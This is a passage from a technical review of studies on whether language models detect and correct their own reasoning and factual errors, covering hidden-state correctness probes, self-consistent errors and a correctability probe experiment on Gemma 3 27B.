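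In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui also computed the average difference between the hidden states when the error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own response. Shifting the hidden state towards the user-message average made the models correct more of their own errors, while shifting it in a random direction generally had little effect. "Wait" barely moved the hidden state along this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

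*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) similarly reports that models explicitly flagged errors more often when their own claims were presented as someone else's. Presenting claims this way worked better than telling models to distrust themselves. The gains were mostly in standard instruction-tuned models, since models that already flagged their errors had little room to improve. Each setting had only 30 cases.

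The 64.5% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui instead presented models' own natural errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helps models catch some natural errors, but they still miss most. They may not know enough to fix those, or they may find the same wrong reasoning convincing no matter who seems to have written it.

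### Finding the faulty step

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, are much better than older models at finding errors in reasoning they are given. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used a test in which the model must identify the first wrong step. On arithmetic problems, GPT-4 found it in 44% of cases and the reasoning model o3 in 91%. On a bracket-matching task, the figures were 17% and 89%. But the models were checking another model's reasoning, and Tsui's results suggest that a model that can find errors there may not find them in its own.

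In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write solutions one complete step at a time. When a solution was wrong, they told the model so and asked it to name the first faulty step. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left.

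When the model wrote its reasoning as separate steps, the remaining text was free of errors in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when it wrote continuous text. New attempts that started from error-free text succeeded two to four times as often as those that started from text still containing an error. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of accurate localisation, because problems with errors that are hard to locate may also be hard to solve. The standard for the first faulty step was also imperfect, since it came from three other language models that all agreed only 51% of the time.

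Giving a model the wrong location for an error can be worse than giving it none. When Li gave models hints based on their own attempts to locate the error, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 of its 30 errors with the hints and 5 without, although Li writes that the hints hurt every model.

Samanta and colleagues then removed the outside signal, so that the model had to decide for itself whether its solution was wrong. The model turned 10.9% of its right answers into wrong ones and fixed 6.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, revision lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above about 36%. When the model judged each solution nine times and revised only if all nine judgments were "wrong", the rates fell to 6.0% and 3.5%.

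A simple safeguard helped more. The system went back to the first answer if the model never accepted a revised solution as correct, or if it flagged a solution as wrong but couldn't find a faulty step. This produced a net gain for most models. The conference summary of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that larger models were better at locating errors but not at judging their own answers.

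### Recovering from inserted errors

Other experiments seem to show much stronger self-correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued from there. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still solved 89.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 96.4% without the inserted error. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special reasoning training, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small model Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

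Von Recum and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters and other material at five points in the models' reasoning. The models usually recovered, although some kinds of interference lengthened their reasoning by more than 200%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check".

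These results show that a model can recover from an error it did not make if it can solve the problem. When the error is its own, the model wrote the wrong step because that step was probable given the text so far, and it may rate the step just as plausible when it rechecks. An inserted error may also contradict the question, which is still in the model's context. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors may have made recovery artificially easy.

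Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared inserted and natural errors in the same models. After they inserted arithmetic errors into GSM8K solutions, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave the right final answer despite uncorrected wrong reasoning in 55–78% of cases. Without inserted errors, the smallest of the three reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the problems. It still gave the right final answer in about one in nine of those failures, or 1.9% of all problems. The other models recovered from an even smaller share. The comparison somewhat understates how often models recover from natural errors, because it leaves out any that the model fixed before it finished reasoning.

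Reasoning models seem to recover from more of their natural errors than other models, at least on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models reached the right answer 40.8% of the time after a detected failure in their reasoning, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the reasoning models had more logical failures (51.1% against 41.4%) but recovered from more of them. Some of these failures may be false starts that a model with shorter reasoning would not have written down, so the two groups may not be recovering from equally serious errors.

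### Training on mistakes

Reasoning models may recover from errors better because their training contains examples of recovery. People usually delete their mistakes before they publish, so ordinary text contains few examples of someone making an error and then fixing it. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in collections of training examples. The median example in the ordinary collections had none, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning-model output were 30 and 170. Reinforcement learning that rewards a right final answer allows a model to make an error along the way and recover from it.

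In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples by training small models from scratch on artificial mathematics problems. Some solutions contained wrong steps, each followed by a marker that cancelled it and then by the right step. On one set of especially hard problems, accuracy was 78% after training on error-free solutions and about 95% after training on the same amount of text with many cancelled errors.

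Adding an error detector to the model trained on error-free solutions helped much less. The model resampled each step the detector flagged, and accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The detector was 99% accurate over all possible steps, but it caught only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually made, because a model's own mistakes are the hard cases. A perfect detector did considerably better, so imperfect detection was part of the problem.

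Ye and colleagues found it hard to add error correction to a model that had been trained only on error-free solutions. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, did not work. Yet when Tsui used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76%. This may be because Ye and colleagues' model had no corrections in its earlier training data, whereas Llama was trained on a vast range of human text that must have included some. Fine-tuning may have brought out an ability Llama already had, which would also explain why a single "Wait" can have such a large effect.

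## Signals in hidden states that an answer is wrong

A probe uses a model's hidden states to estimate whether its answer is right, whereas a second look depends on what the model writes about that answer.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was true, a score now called P(True). *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a small neural network to detect falsehoods from hidden states. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one 7-billion-parameter model, probing those tokens instead of the last token raised the AUROC on trivia questions from 0.71 to 0.85.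 But probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. Researchers have since built correctness probes for program code and for long chains of reasoning (e.g. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026).

### Two probes on one sum

In arithmetic, researchers can look for the model's answer and the right answer separately. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the small model Gemma 2 2B pairs of three-digit numbers to add, with totals below 1,000. The model gets about 99% of these sums right, and nearly all its mistakes include a wrong hundreds digit, so the probes had to predict only that digit. The method has four steps:

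1. Collect 800 sums, about half of which the model gets wrong.
2. Save the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.
3. Train one probe to predict the hundreds digit that the model is about to write, and another to predict the hundreds digit of the true total.
4. Flag an error whenever the two probes disagree.

Suppose the model is about to answer 737 to 652 + 185, but the correct answer is 837. If the first probe gives 7 and the second gives 8, the method flags the sum.

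In the later layers, the ten digits lie roughly on a circle. One type of probe therefore projects the hidden state $x$ onto a plane, using two learned vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, and converts the angle into a digit:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

This simple probe did about as well as a neural network. In the last layers, probes predicted both the model's digit and the true digit with over 90% accuracy. Checking whether the two predictions differed also identified errors with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

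The second probe might have been adding the two numbers itself, since the hidden state also contains them. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could read each digit of the two numbers with 88–100% accuracy but could not recover the total, which became readable only in later layers. They conclude that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the right total, which the probe refines and the model sometimes fails to use.

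A detector that does well on a balanced test can still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use. The model gets about 100 of every 10,000 such sums wrong. A detector with 95% accuracy on both right and wrong sums would flag 95 of those errors along with 495 right answers, so only about one flag in six would mark an actual error.

Sun and colleagues also used flags to prompt corrections. The model solved word problems that needed only addition and wrote each step as an equation. For this test, they used a single network, trained on plain sums to tell right answers from wrong ones, instead of comparing two probes. The network flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation.

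The best wordings of the warning corrected 21 of the 178 detected errors (11.8%) and left all 22 right steps unchanged. Sun and colleagues report no results for a retry without the warning, so even those 21 corrections may not be due to it.

On other tasks, probes have also recovered right answers that a model failed to give. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right value in 73.9% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports a weaker effect, averaging about 32% across 14 models against a baseline of 12.5%. Researchers had to train these probes on the right answers, so a model could not use them to correct itself unaided.

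### Scoring a whole answer

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a detector that uses the hidden states of the whole question and answer instead of those of a single token. Gnosis compresses the final-layer vectors of all the tokens into a fixed-size summary. It does the same with the model's attention maps, which show how much each token draws on every other. A small network then uses both summaries to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

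Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters and leaves the model unchanged. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it on a model's automatically graded answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. Because the summaries have a fixed size, a check takes about 25 milliseconds even for answers of up to 24,000 tokens.

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics, compared with 0.86 for a probe on the final answer token. On trivia, Gnosis scored 0.87 and the probe 0.71. Gnosis also beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, in most comparisons. One exception was mathematics answers from the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, where Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

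The 0.95 may partly reflect the choice of problems. The mathematics test combined several contests, some much harder than others, and a detector would score well above 0.5 just by recognising the harder contests. A Gnosis detector trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also scored 0.93 on a related 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.96 for a detector trained on that model's own answers. Much of the signal is therefore common to related models. Ghasemabadi and Niu did not test whether a model could repair the answers that Gnosis flagged.

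### Scoring a question before the answer

A probe can make a prediction even before the model starts to answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, saved the hidden state at the last token of each question. They averaged the vectors for questions the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score for a new question is its position along that direction:

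$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\|w\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the direction on trivia questions and then applied it to other kinds of question in six models.

| Questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Trivia (new questions from the same collection) | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
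| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction transfers well between factual subjects and even to simple arithmetic, but it is nearly useless for word problems. Directions fitted to GSM8K, a set of math word problems, did reasonably well on it, so the hidden states contain some information about success on word problems, but in a different form. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures for probes used to distinguish true statements from false ones, depending on the layer, the instructions and the difficulty of the task.

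The lowest scores tended to go to questions that the model answered with "I don't know". Some wrong answers with high scores were near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne's birth year. The score therefore seems to track how familiar the model is with the subject. It would probably be low for the parish chapel, but it could not be used to separate good samples from bad ones, because every answer to the same question gets the same score.

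### Difficulty and self-judgment

If correctness probes mostly measure how hard a question is, another model's hidden states should work almost as well as the model's own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size, using only the question. Over all questions, probes on another model's hidden states generally did as well as probes on the model's own. Any two models were right or wrong together on 75–80% of the questions, which helps explain this result. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

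Difficulty matters less when a probe compares several attempts at the same problem. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model's written solutions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new mathematics problems. They then sampled 12 solutions per problem and used the probe to select one. The selected solution was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one solution was right for 88% of the problems, so the probe often selected a wrong solution when a right one was available. In a separate small test, wrong solutions tended to get worse scores than right ones to the same problem, so difficulty does not explain the whole signal.

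Yuan and colleagues also tried using the signal to correct answers. Retrying every answer lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%, and using the probe to choose between the first and second answers brought it back to 60%. Retrying only the wrong answers, as a perfect detector would allow, raised accuracy from 60% to only 61%. Better detection would have helped very little, because the model rarely fixed its errors.

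A correctness probe may also pick up the model's own verdict on its answer, which usually agrees with the truth. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected right answers that a model rejected when asked about them and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu trained simple correctness probes on mathematics and tested them on questions about actors, and also did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with an AUROC of 0.57–0.87 for that ordering. This suggests that a probe may fail on errors the model would endorse, but it does not show how often that happens in ordinary use, because Lu selected cases where the model's verdict was confident.

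### Errors that every sample repeats

Many detectors treat disagreement among samples as a sign of error, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such an error self-consistent. They take the model's greedy answer $r^g$ and draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if $r^g$ is wrong and

$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \cdots \equiv r_{15} \equiv r^g$$

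where $\equiv$ means that two answers have the same meaning. Any other error is inconsistent. An assistant that dates the chapel to 1874 in all 16 answers makes a self-consistent error, whereas one that sometimes says 1868 makes an inconsistent one.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. None of the nine is a reasoning model, so the trend may not hold for models that reason at length.

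They then tested detectors on two sets of answers, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with the same number of inconsistent ones. Both sets also contained right answers. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, were:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
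| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between samples. It groups ten sampled answers by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Ten equivalent answers give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. A self-consistent error nearly always gets 0, the most confident score possible, while some right answers come with a little variation and look less certain. That is how the AUROC can fall below 0.5.

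This failure is almost inevitable because Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors by agreement between samples. The drop for the probes is more informative because the definition doesn't involve hidden states. For probes trained and tested on the same dataset, the drop ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 across four models and two datasets. These probes still detect many self-consistent errors, but they miss more of them than of other errors.

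A likely reason is that a model can produce a false answer in the same way as a true one. For example, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago helps a model say correctly that he studied there, but can also lead it to say wrongly that he was born there.

Cheang and colleagues classified an error as association-driven if blocking the model's attention to the subject's name changed its predictions more than it did for the average right answer. Probes on LLaMA-3-8B separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.58–0.69, compared with 0.91–0.93 for the other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. They did not classify errors by repeated sampling, but the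 model's output probabilities were concentrated when it made association-driven errors, so many of these errors would probably be self-consistent.

### Adding another model's hidden states

Self-consistent errors tend to differ between models. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Llama may have answered some of the others wrongly too, with a different wrong answer or several. But it rarely made Qwen's error consistently, so its hidden states could provide evidence that Qwen's lacked.

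Tan and colleagues used this in a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe scores the verifier's hidden state. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' error scores:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

Using Qwen2.5 14B as the verifier raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's hidden states were less useful when the models disagreed on factual questions. The two results are compatible because their probes used only the question, whereas the verifier also processes the answer and can detect a mismatch with its stored knowledge.

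Some of the gain comes from using a more capable model. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5 7B, the best $\lambda$ was 1, so the combined score did not use the smaller model's hidden states. But a model smaller than Qwen2.5 7B also helped: a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845. Neither improvement is evidence that the model being checked encodes more about its own errors.

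### A low score does not mean a retry will work

Self-consistent errors are the hardest to detect, and they are also the hardest to fix by retrying, because the model has already repeated them in 15 fresh attempts. This doesn't mean that a low correctness score is a sign that a retry will help.

A detector might give a guess at the chapel's date as low a score as the miscounted days, although rechecking would fix only the count. A high score can also mislead. A model that always says Obama was born in Chicago may look confident to every detector, even though it could correct the error immediately by checking an encyclopaedia.

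In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the detector flagged both the 21 errors that the model went on to fix and the 157 that it did not. The detector's training labels marked answers only as right or wrong, so it was not trained to score the two groups differently.

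## Signals that a revised answer will be right

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of its wrong answers a model would fix. The model revised each answer once, without outside feedback. They report that the model's hidden states contain information about which revisions will succeed, while its log-probabilities and stated confidence do not. This is the most direct test so far of whether a model encodes that an answer can be fixed, and not only that it is wrong.

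### First-order and second-order confidence

The experiment is based on a distinction from the neuroscience of decision-making. In a first-order account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines how confident the system is in it. For a language model, that signal is the answer's probability. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4 as the capital of Australia. Greedy decoding picks Sydney, and Sydney will still rank first if the model checks the same probabilities again. In a second-order account, a partly independent process evaluates the finished answer, and that process can rank another answer higher.

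Kumaran and colleagues compare producing and evaluating an answer to recall and recognition in human memory. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may say Sydney, hear the word, and recognise that it is wrong. Recognition differs from recall because the person can compare the question with a candidate answer instead of working from the question alone. If a language model also evaluates answers differently from how it produces them, it could reject its own answer without any new information and then find a better one.

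They also write that a purely first-order system cannot detect its errors, which is too strong. Such a system can't rank another answer above its own, but it can use a low probability as a sign that its answer may be wrong. In their own data, log-probabilities (AUROC 0.76) separated right first answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did (0.74).

### The newline after the answer

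An earlier paper with the same lead author, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), identified the hidden state at the newline just after the answer as a place to look for this evaluation. A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later. The newline is not part of the answer, but its hidden state can contain information about both the question and the answer. This state helps to separate the two possibilities because attention in these models reaches only backwards, so the state cannot reflect a later instruction.

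The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer Google model with public weights. The researchers computed directions in the newline's hidden state that distinguish high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Shifting the hidden state along these directions raised or lowered the confidence Gemma then reported. The effect of such shifts was strongest at layers 21–25 for the newline and at layers 30–35 for the colon just before the confidence rating.

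They also transplanted the newline state from a low-confidence answer into Gemma as it processed a high-confidence one. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Transplants between two high-confidence answers had less effect, and transplants at the token after the newline had none. This is good evidence that Gemma computes something like an evaluation at the newline and uses it later. The newline state also explained differences in stated confidence that the log-probabilities did not.

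### Answer, verify, revise

To test error correction, Kumaran and colleagues put Gemma through three phases:

1. **Answer.** Gemma gives a short answer to a trivia question, without reasoning, and picks one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. **Verify.** A new prompt shows Gemma the question and its answer, followed by a newline and an instruction to reply Y or N on whether the answer is correct. The researchers save the hidden state at that newline.
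3. **Revise.** Another prompt adds the Y or N and asks what Gemma believes the correct answer is.

All three phases use greedy decoding. GPT-4o graded the first and second answers against the answer key.

Gemma's accuracy on 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after revision. In the second phase, Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. In both groups, only about a third of the changes produced the right answer. Gemma's verdict therefore predicted whether it would revise an error, but not whether the revised answer would be correct.

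A probe on the newline state at layer 30 predicted Gemma's verdict on its own answer with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of the log-probability, the stated confidence and the actual correctness of the answer. For wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the combination 0.715. Gemma's verdicts included many endorsements of wrong answers, so these scores do not measure how well the state tracks whether an answer is correct.

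The test of correctability used the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. A wrong answer that stays the same stays wrong, so any score that predicts whether Gemma will change its answer also predicts success over the whole set of errors. Among all 1,764 wrong answers, the strength of the verdict (the gap between the log-probabilities of Y and N) predicted a right second answer with an AUROC of 0.740, almost as well as the probe's 0.751. Among the changed answers, that advantage disappeared:

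| Predictor of a successful change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the first answer | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence | 0.524 |
| Strength of the verdict | 0.531 |
| These three combined | 0.475 |
| Probe at the newline | 0.614 |

The probe's score of 0.614 is slightly better than chance. A standard approximation for this number of cases gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.66. Comparing the probe with the combined baseline of 0.475 slightly exaggerates its advantage. The fairer comparison is with 0.5, because a score below 0.5 here reflects fitted noise.

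Suppose an assistant used this probe to score its errors, then revised the better-scoring half and looked up the rest. If a third of all revisions succeed, and the scores for successful and failed revisions follow bell curves of equal width, about 40% of revisions in the better-scoring half would succeed. About 26% would have succeeded in the other half. Using the probe could save a few searches, but it would be only somewhat better than choosing at random which errors to revise.

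The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, which improved from 58.5% to 63.2% on 3,500 trivia questions. On the 741 wrong answers that Qwen changed, the probe had an AUROC of 0.679 and the baseline 0.575. The effect is therefore similar in size to Gemma's, and it is useful to see it in a model from another developer. In the main text, the researchers instead compare 0.774 for the probe with 0.568 for the behavioural signals. Those figures cover all wrong answers, including the ones Qwen left unchanged, and the appendix gives the baseline for that test as 0.719.

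### From a prediction to knowledge

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The newline state predicts which changes will produce a right answer.
2. The model's outputs do not predict this.
3. The difficulty of the question and the wording of the text do not explain the prediction.
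4. A change succeeds when the model has relevant knowledge that its first answer did not use.
5. The newline state therefore encodes whether the model has that knowledge.

The results in both models support the prediction, though it is weak. The claim about the model's outputs is broader than the evidence, because the researchers tested only three of them. They did not test the probabilities of alternative answers. If Gemma first answers "Sydney" but gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, a successful revision seems more likely than if no other city gets more than 0.01. These probabilities would be available from the model's output without a probe.

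To control for difficulty, they sampled 20 answers to each question at temperature 1 and recorded the share that were right. Adding the probe's score to this share and the behavioural signals raised the AUROC for predicting a right second answer from 0.915 to 0.934, so the newline state contains information beyond how often the model gets a question right. But this test almost certainly covered far more than the 856 changed errors, because statistical fit improved about ten times as much as it did on those errors alone. In a wider set, a probe can do well by recognising answers that were right from the start.

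The share of right samples is also the most important baseline for the probe, because it estimates how often a plain retry would succeed. The most important comparison would be between the two on the 856 changed errors alone, but the paper does not report it.

The researchers also found that the direction that predicts Gemma's verdict was almost perpendicular to the one that predicts the share of correct samples. They take this as evidence that the newline signal is not a proxy for difficulty. This finding is weak evidence about correctability because the comparison uses the detection probe. Two random directions in a 5,376-dimensional space would also be nearly perpendicular.

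Another control used only word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer. It added nothing to the behavioural signals, and it predicted whether the second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.585, which Kumaran and colleagues describe as near chance. They do not state which answers this figure covers. If it covers the 856 changed errors, these surface features account for most of the probe's performance, but if it covers all the questions, it is weak evidence about those errors.

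A stricter way to rule out question difficulty as the explanation is to compare answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for correctness in models that pass text through the same layers several times. Across questions, a baseline that included features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. But the hidden states still carried a signal about correctness when two answers to the same question were compared. An equivalent test of correctability would compare several wrong answers to one question, some of which the model went on to fix. The Gemma experiment doesn't allow that comparison because it used greedy decoding, which gives only one first answer and one revision per question.

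A link between successful correction and unused knowledge is plausible for trivia, but the experiment does not show that the model found the better answer by evaluating its first one. The first prompt demanded a short answer without reasoning, but the last prompt had no such restriction, and the second answers often included reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can help a model retrieve stored facts that it cannot recall directly, so the extra text alone may have fixed many of the errors.

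Kumaran and colleagues argue that greedy decoding rules out luck and that any improvement must come from the internal evaluation. Greedy decoding does rule out random sampling, but a different prompt can produce a different greedy answer, and the paper includes no fresh attempt under the looser prompt for comparison. The model could also be guessing by elimination. If two cities were both likely answers, a model that rejects the first may happen to be left with the right one. Grading adds some noise too, since GPT-4o's grades for the second answers agreed with exact text matching only 83.8% of the time.

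### The causal experiments are about detection

The probe learned from a record of which revisions succeeded, and Gemma had no such record when it revised. A direction that separates the successes from the failures may therefore play no part in Gemma's revisions. Kumaran and colleagues ran causal experiments on the newline state, but these experiments measured the Y or N verdict rather than the success of the revision. They used a measure of sensitivity called d′:

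$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers endorsed}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers endorsed})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that endorses right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the input vectors for the answer with averages from other questions, which removed the information about which answer Gemma was checking. This lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer, a method called activation patching. Doing this for the newline token at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. The newline state therefore contains enough information to support much of Gemma's error detection.

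In the second experiment, they left the answer intact and replaced hidden states with averages. Doing this at the newline alone did not affect detection, but doing it at the last token of the answer severely impaired detection in the early and middle layers. Replacing both at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 for the answer token alone. The two positions seem to hold copies of the same information, so Gemma can do without the newline as long as the answer token is intact.

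The correctability probe's success does not show that Gemma uses the signal the probe detects. Probes could also predict the verdict from later tokens in the verification prompt, but restoring those tokens had no effect on error detection. To show that Gemma uses a correctability signal, researchers would have to alter it and see whether more or fewer revisions succeed.

Yuan and colleagues tried to repair written mathematical solutions by editing hidden states. They blended the hidden state of a right solution into that of a wrong solution to the same problem. With equal parts of each, the accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter model fell to 0%. They conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. But they also explain that the blended states were incompatible with the surrounding computation. Because the edit broke the model, the experiment can't show whether the signal normally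 affects the model's answers.

It is also somewhat unclear what the newline state represents. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and later choose between giving that answer to an imagined user and replying "I don't know". In two Gemma models, the hidden state just after the answer reflected this later choice more than whether the answer was right, even though the prompt had not yet mentioned the choice. The directions for the choice and for correctness were roughly perpendicular.

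That fits the very high AUROC for predicting Gemma's Y or N verdict. Much of what a probe detects at the newline may be how likely the model is to keep its answer. But this can't fully explain the AUROC of 0.614 for correctability, because Gemma had abandoned its first answer in all 856 cases.

### Planted answers and sentence pairs

Much higher AUROCs come from two variations on the experiment. In one, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's own answer with a wrong answer written by GPT-4o and described it as "the candidate's answer". They used 1,929 trivia questions and three kinds of planted answer:

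| Planted answer | Answers Gemma changed | AUROC, strength of the verdict | AUROC, probe at the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 75% | 0.656 | 0.859 |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 93% | 0.697 | 0.822 |
| Unrelated to the question | 99% | 0.711 | 0.813 |

The AUROCs measure how well each signal predicts which changes gave the right answer. The paper describes the behavioural signals as at or near chance at this, which is true of stated confidence (0.51–0.52) but not of the verdict's strength.

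Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the probe did better because the changed answers were more numerous and more varied than in the main experiment. A simpler explanation is that the task was different. If the planted answer to the question about Australia's capital is "a violin", Gemma only has to answer the question, not find a flaw in its own recall, and it had already answered most of these questions correctly. Between 83% and 89% of its changes to planted answers were right, compared with about a third of its changes to its own errors. A probe could score well by detecting whether Gemma can answer the question correctly, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had already shown to be possible before a model answers. The AUROC for planted answers would be much more informative if it were calculated only on questions that Gemma first got wrong.

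The other variation used MNLI, in which the model decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Gemma hardly ever revised its answers outside the neutral cases, so the analysis covers only those. Its accuracy on them rose from 59.4% to 66.1%. Among the 663 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer was right with an AUROC of 0.862, while the behavioural signals were close to chance at 0.512. About 90% of the new answers were right, which left only about 70 failures to compare with some 590 successes.

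With only three labels, which one Gemma gave first could explain such a high score. If "neutral" refers to the correct label, every wrong first answer was either "entailment" or "contradiction". Suppose Gemma usually moved from "entailment" to "neutral" but often moved from "contradiction" to "entailment". The probe could then predict whether the revised answer would be right from the word just before the newline.

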